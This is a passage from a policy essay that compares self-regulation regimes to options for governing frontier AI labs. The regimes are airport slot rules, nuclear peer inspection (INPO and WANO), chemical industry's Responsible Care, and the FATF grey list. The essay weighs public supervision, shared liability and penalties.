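The sharing formula has a much weaker record. Governments didn't activate it in 1979, when cutbacks in Iran contributed to a 120% rise in oil prices within a year. Alm (1981) doubted that it would work in an emergency, because countries had already made so many special deals for their own oil. Governments have since preferred to release emergency stocks together, as they did in 1991, 2005 and 2022. Stockpiling suits oil better than chips, which lose value in storage.

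### Airport slots and the 80% rule

For decades, airlines have shared out scarce airport capacity through slots, which are permissions to use a busy airport's runway and terminal at a set time. Organisations representing airlines, airports and slot coordinators write the worldwide guidelines together, and EU law makes similar rules binding. A coordinator independent of the airlines applies the rules at each airport.

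An airline that uses at least 80% of a series of slots in one season can keep the series for the same season next year. For example, an airline with the 8 a.m. slot every Monday for 30 weeks must use it at least 24 times. Otherwise, the series goes into a pool, and newcomers have first claim on half of that pool.

The pool is often tiny, so newcomers' half of it is too. If an airport has 1,000 series and airlines keep 980 of them, the pool is 20 and newcomers have first claim on 10, or 1% of the total. At some airports, newcomers can also buy slots from established airlines. Oman Air reportedly paid $75 million for one pair at London Heathrow in 2016. British Airways and its sister airlines hold about half of Heathrow's slots, most of which they didn't have to buy.

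The 80% rule stops airlines from keeping slots they don't use, but it also rewards pointless flights. In the winter of 2021–22, Lufthansa said it would operate 18,000 unnecessary flights to keep its slots, even though the EU had temporarily lowered the threshold to 50%.

A similar rule for compute would favour large labs, as allocation by past holdings would. It would also encourage labs to run useless calculations, which would be harder to detect than empty planes because a pointless experiment can look much like an unsuccessful one from outside.

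Compute could be easier to reallocate than runway slots, because the supply of AI chips grows quickly while Heathrow has had two main runways for decades. If the world's stock of chips doubled in a year, half of all chips would be new. A body that controlled the new chips could change the labs' shares much faster than a coordinator can change the airlines' shares, provided it didn't promise to preserve the old shares.

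### Nuclear operators that inspect each other

American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. INPO writes standards that go beyond the legal minimum and sends teams, including staff from other operators, to inspect each plant. Every company licensed to build or operate a commercial nuclear plant in the United States is a member, according to the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which includes a chapter by INPO.

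INPO looks captured by the industry. Its board consists of its chief executive and the heads of member companies, some of its staff are on loan from those companies, and the outsiders on its advisory council can only give advice. SAFA could easily have a more independent board.

Yet the industry's record has improved a lot. American reactors produced less than 60% of their maximum output in 1980. In 2024 the typical plant was available to produce more than 93%, a similar but not identical measure. Radiation doses and accidents among workers were also near record lows. These figures measure reliability and everyday safety better than the chance of a meltdown. INPO also reports some problems, including a rise in emergency reactor shutdowns in late 2023 and early 2024.

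INPO can't claim all the credit. In ANS's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), Jeff Place of INPO gives most of it to the power companies' staff. NEI, the industry's lobby group, also credits a strong independent regulator in *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020).

The regulator, the NRC, gives INPO much of its power. INPO manages the accreditation of training programmes, and the NRC accepts accredited programmes as meeting its rules, so fewer inspections are needed. NRC staff still watch the process. If a plant loses its accreditation, the operator has to explain why to the NRC, which can inspect immediately and issue orders. INPO has also twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant. One of those cases ended in a shutdown order, according to *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000).

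Operators also have to help pay for each other's accidents. Each large plant carries $500 million of liability insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every operator must contribute up to about $158 million for each reactor it owns, plus a surcharge of up to 5%. With 95 reactors, this makes about $16.3 billion available. A company with ten reactors could owe more than $1.5 billion for an accident at another company's plant, so it has a strong reason to want that plant inspected. The operators' mutual insurer also covers essentially all American nuclear utility property, according to Captive International's *Nuclear power mutuals ratings affirmed*.

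The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which operators founded after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, is a closer comparison for an international AI body. It also relies on inspections by peers, but no world regulator backs it. The owner of the Fukushima plant in Japan belonged to WANO when a tsunami caused three meltdowns there in 2011. WANO then extended its reviews to how operators manage the design features that keep a reactor safe, according to Nuclear Plant Journal (2018). It still doesn't evaluate the plant's design. An AI body that reviewed a lab's procedures without testing its models would have a similar gap.

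Peer inspection would also be harder for AI labs than for nuclear operators. American power companies rarely compete directly for each other's customers, so one can admit a mistake to another with little risk of losing business. AI labs do compete, and if Anthropic's engineers inspected an unreleased OpenAI model, they might learn how to improve Anthropic's models. Nuclear inspectors can also draw on decades of experience with similar reactors, whereas nobody has run a frontier model for more than a few years.

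### Responsible Care and the missing penalties

In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. According to Nash, trade associations tend to write environmental codes when the public considers their industry unsafe or untrustworthy. The main American chemical association did so in 1989 and made its programme, Responsible Care, a condition of membership.

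Responsible Care had six codes with more than 100 management practices, but it didn't tell companies how much to reduce pollution. Each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress. The association could expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it hadn't expelled anyone for this when King and Lenox studied the programme.

King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They used the emissions plants had to report to the US government and gave more weight to more toxic chemicals. For each year, they predicted a plant's emissions from its size and branch of industry, then measured how far actual emissions were above or below the prediction. They combined plants' scores into a score for each company and compared how quickly members and non-members improved.

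Members improved more slowly than non-members, by about 0.045 points a year. This is small compared with the variation in companies' scores (a standard deviation of 0.8). The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, but that test had little statistical power because few companies joined or left during the period. The study is therefore good evidence that the programme didn't speed up its members' progress, but weak evidence that it slowed them down.

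Members also polluted more than similar companies to begin with, though King and Lenox concede that they might simply have reported their emissions more carefully. Members may have joined for protection, since a company with a bad record could point to its membership after an accident. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) lists attracting the wrong members among the main problems of self-regulation, along with members that join but don't make the effort.

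*Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, a later study by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, dealt with that difference between members and non-members more directly. They examined 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated each company's likelihood of joining partly from conditions at its other plants, such as strict local rules, that shouldn't directly affect pollution at the plant being studied. They found no reduction in pollution relative to output, which they approximated by the number of employees. In several versions of the analysis, membership raised toxic air pollution by 7% to 9%, enough to cancel more than a year of the industry's average progress.

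Both studies cover the years before Responsible Care introduced outside certification, so they don't show how well the stricter version works. Like the earlier version, Google's proposed audits and the White House Accord let companies write their own standards, but both add outside auditors.

A shirker is easier to notice among six AI labs than among 160 chemical companies. But researchers could detect the failure of Responsible Care only because the government already made plants report their emissions, including plants outside the programme. There is no comparable public record of AI incidents. If a programme for labs failed in the same way, outsiders might not find out for years.

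### How the Financial Action Task Force reaches outsiders

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a body of governments, not companies, but it is a useful comparison because it gets countries to follow rules they didn't write, which Altman's forum would also have to do. Ho and colleagues include it among their models for an international AI standards body.

FATF has 40 recommendations against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. Assessors from other countries check whether a government has passed the necessary laws and whether those laws work. A country with serious weaknesses usually gets about a year to improve. If it doesn't, FATF can put it on a public "grey list" with an agreed action plan. FATF puts the countries with the most serious weaknesses on a blacklist and can ask other governments to take measures against them.

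Banks do much of the enforcement. A bank in London may ask more questions about a payment from a grey-listed country, or decide that business there isn't worth the trouble. In a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduces a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of its GDP. Even governments that dislike the rules therefore have a strong reason to adopt them.

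In 2022 FATF reported that 76% of the countries it had assessed had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36% in 2012, but that countries had been much less successful at putting them into practice. An AI body could have the same problem if countries passed model-testing laws to keep their access to chips but had nobody able to run the tests.

Like the atomic agency, FATF is easier on its strongest members. In its 2016 assessment, FATF gave the United States the lowest possible rating for its rules on identifying the real owners of companies, but never grey-listed the country.

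The threat works because most countries need access to banks in New York and London. Losing access to American models and chips would be a weaker threat, at least to China. Banks can also be fined for ignoring the risks in a listed country. A lab that kept selling to a country on an AI blacklist would face no such penalty unless its own government created one.

### Which of these conditions does AI have?

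| Body | Public authority behind it | Do members pay for others' failures? | Penalty | Disaster | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | US nuclear regulator | Yes, through shared liability | Regulator can act on its findings | Three Mile Island | Large improvement, partly its own work |
| WANO | National regulators only | Not worldwide | Mostly pressure from peers | Chernobyl | Unclear; missed the danger at Fukushima |
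| Responsible Care before certification | None behind the programme | Only through reputation | Expulsion, which it hadn't used | Bhopal | No measurable benefit to members' emissions |
| FATF | Member governments | No | Public listing | None in particular | Better laws, weaker practice |

A public supervisor makes the clearest difference. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company and have no stake in the result. FINRA also has a public supervisor, but SAFA wouldn't. European regulators can enforce the AI Act against SAFA's members, but there is no reported plan for SAFA to pass its findings to them, as INPO has done with the NRC.

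AI labs don't share liability either, though governments could require it. Suppose each lab had to contribute up to $2 billion to the cost of any serious accident. A lab that saw a 5% yearly chance of a rival causing one would expect to lose up to $100 million a year because of that rival. Thomas estimates that this would pay for a hundred good engineers to inspect the rival. The law that makes American nuclear operators share liability caps the industry's total liability for an accident in return. AI labs would probably ask for a cap too, and a low one would leave victims to bear much of the cost.

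Expulsion matters only if the company loses something valuable. A lab could leave SAFA and still rent chips, sell models and hire staff. Insurers could change this by refusing to cover non-member labs, and governments could stop buying from those labs. Either step would make a right of appeal for outsiders more important.

AI has had alarming incidents, but none comparable to Chernobyl or Bhopal, and even Bhopal didn't make Responsible Care effective. A disaster can bring companies together because the public blames all of them, as it did in the chemical industry, where most people didn't distinguish one company from another. AI companies don't yet share a reputation to the same extent. A meltdown at one nuclear plant would hurt the owners of all the others, but when the US government cut off Anthropic's models in June, Cohere gained potential customers.
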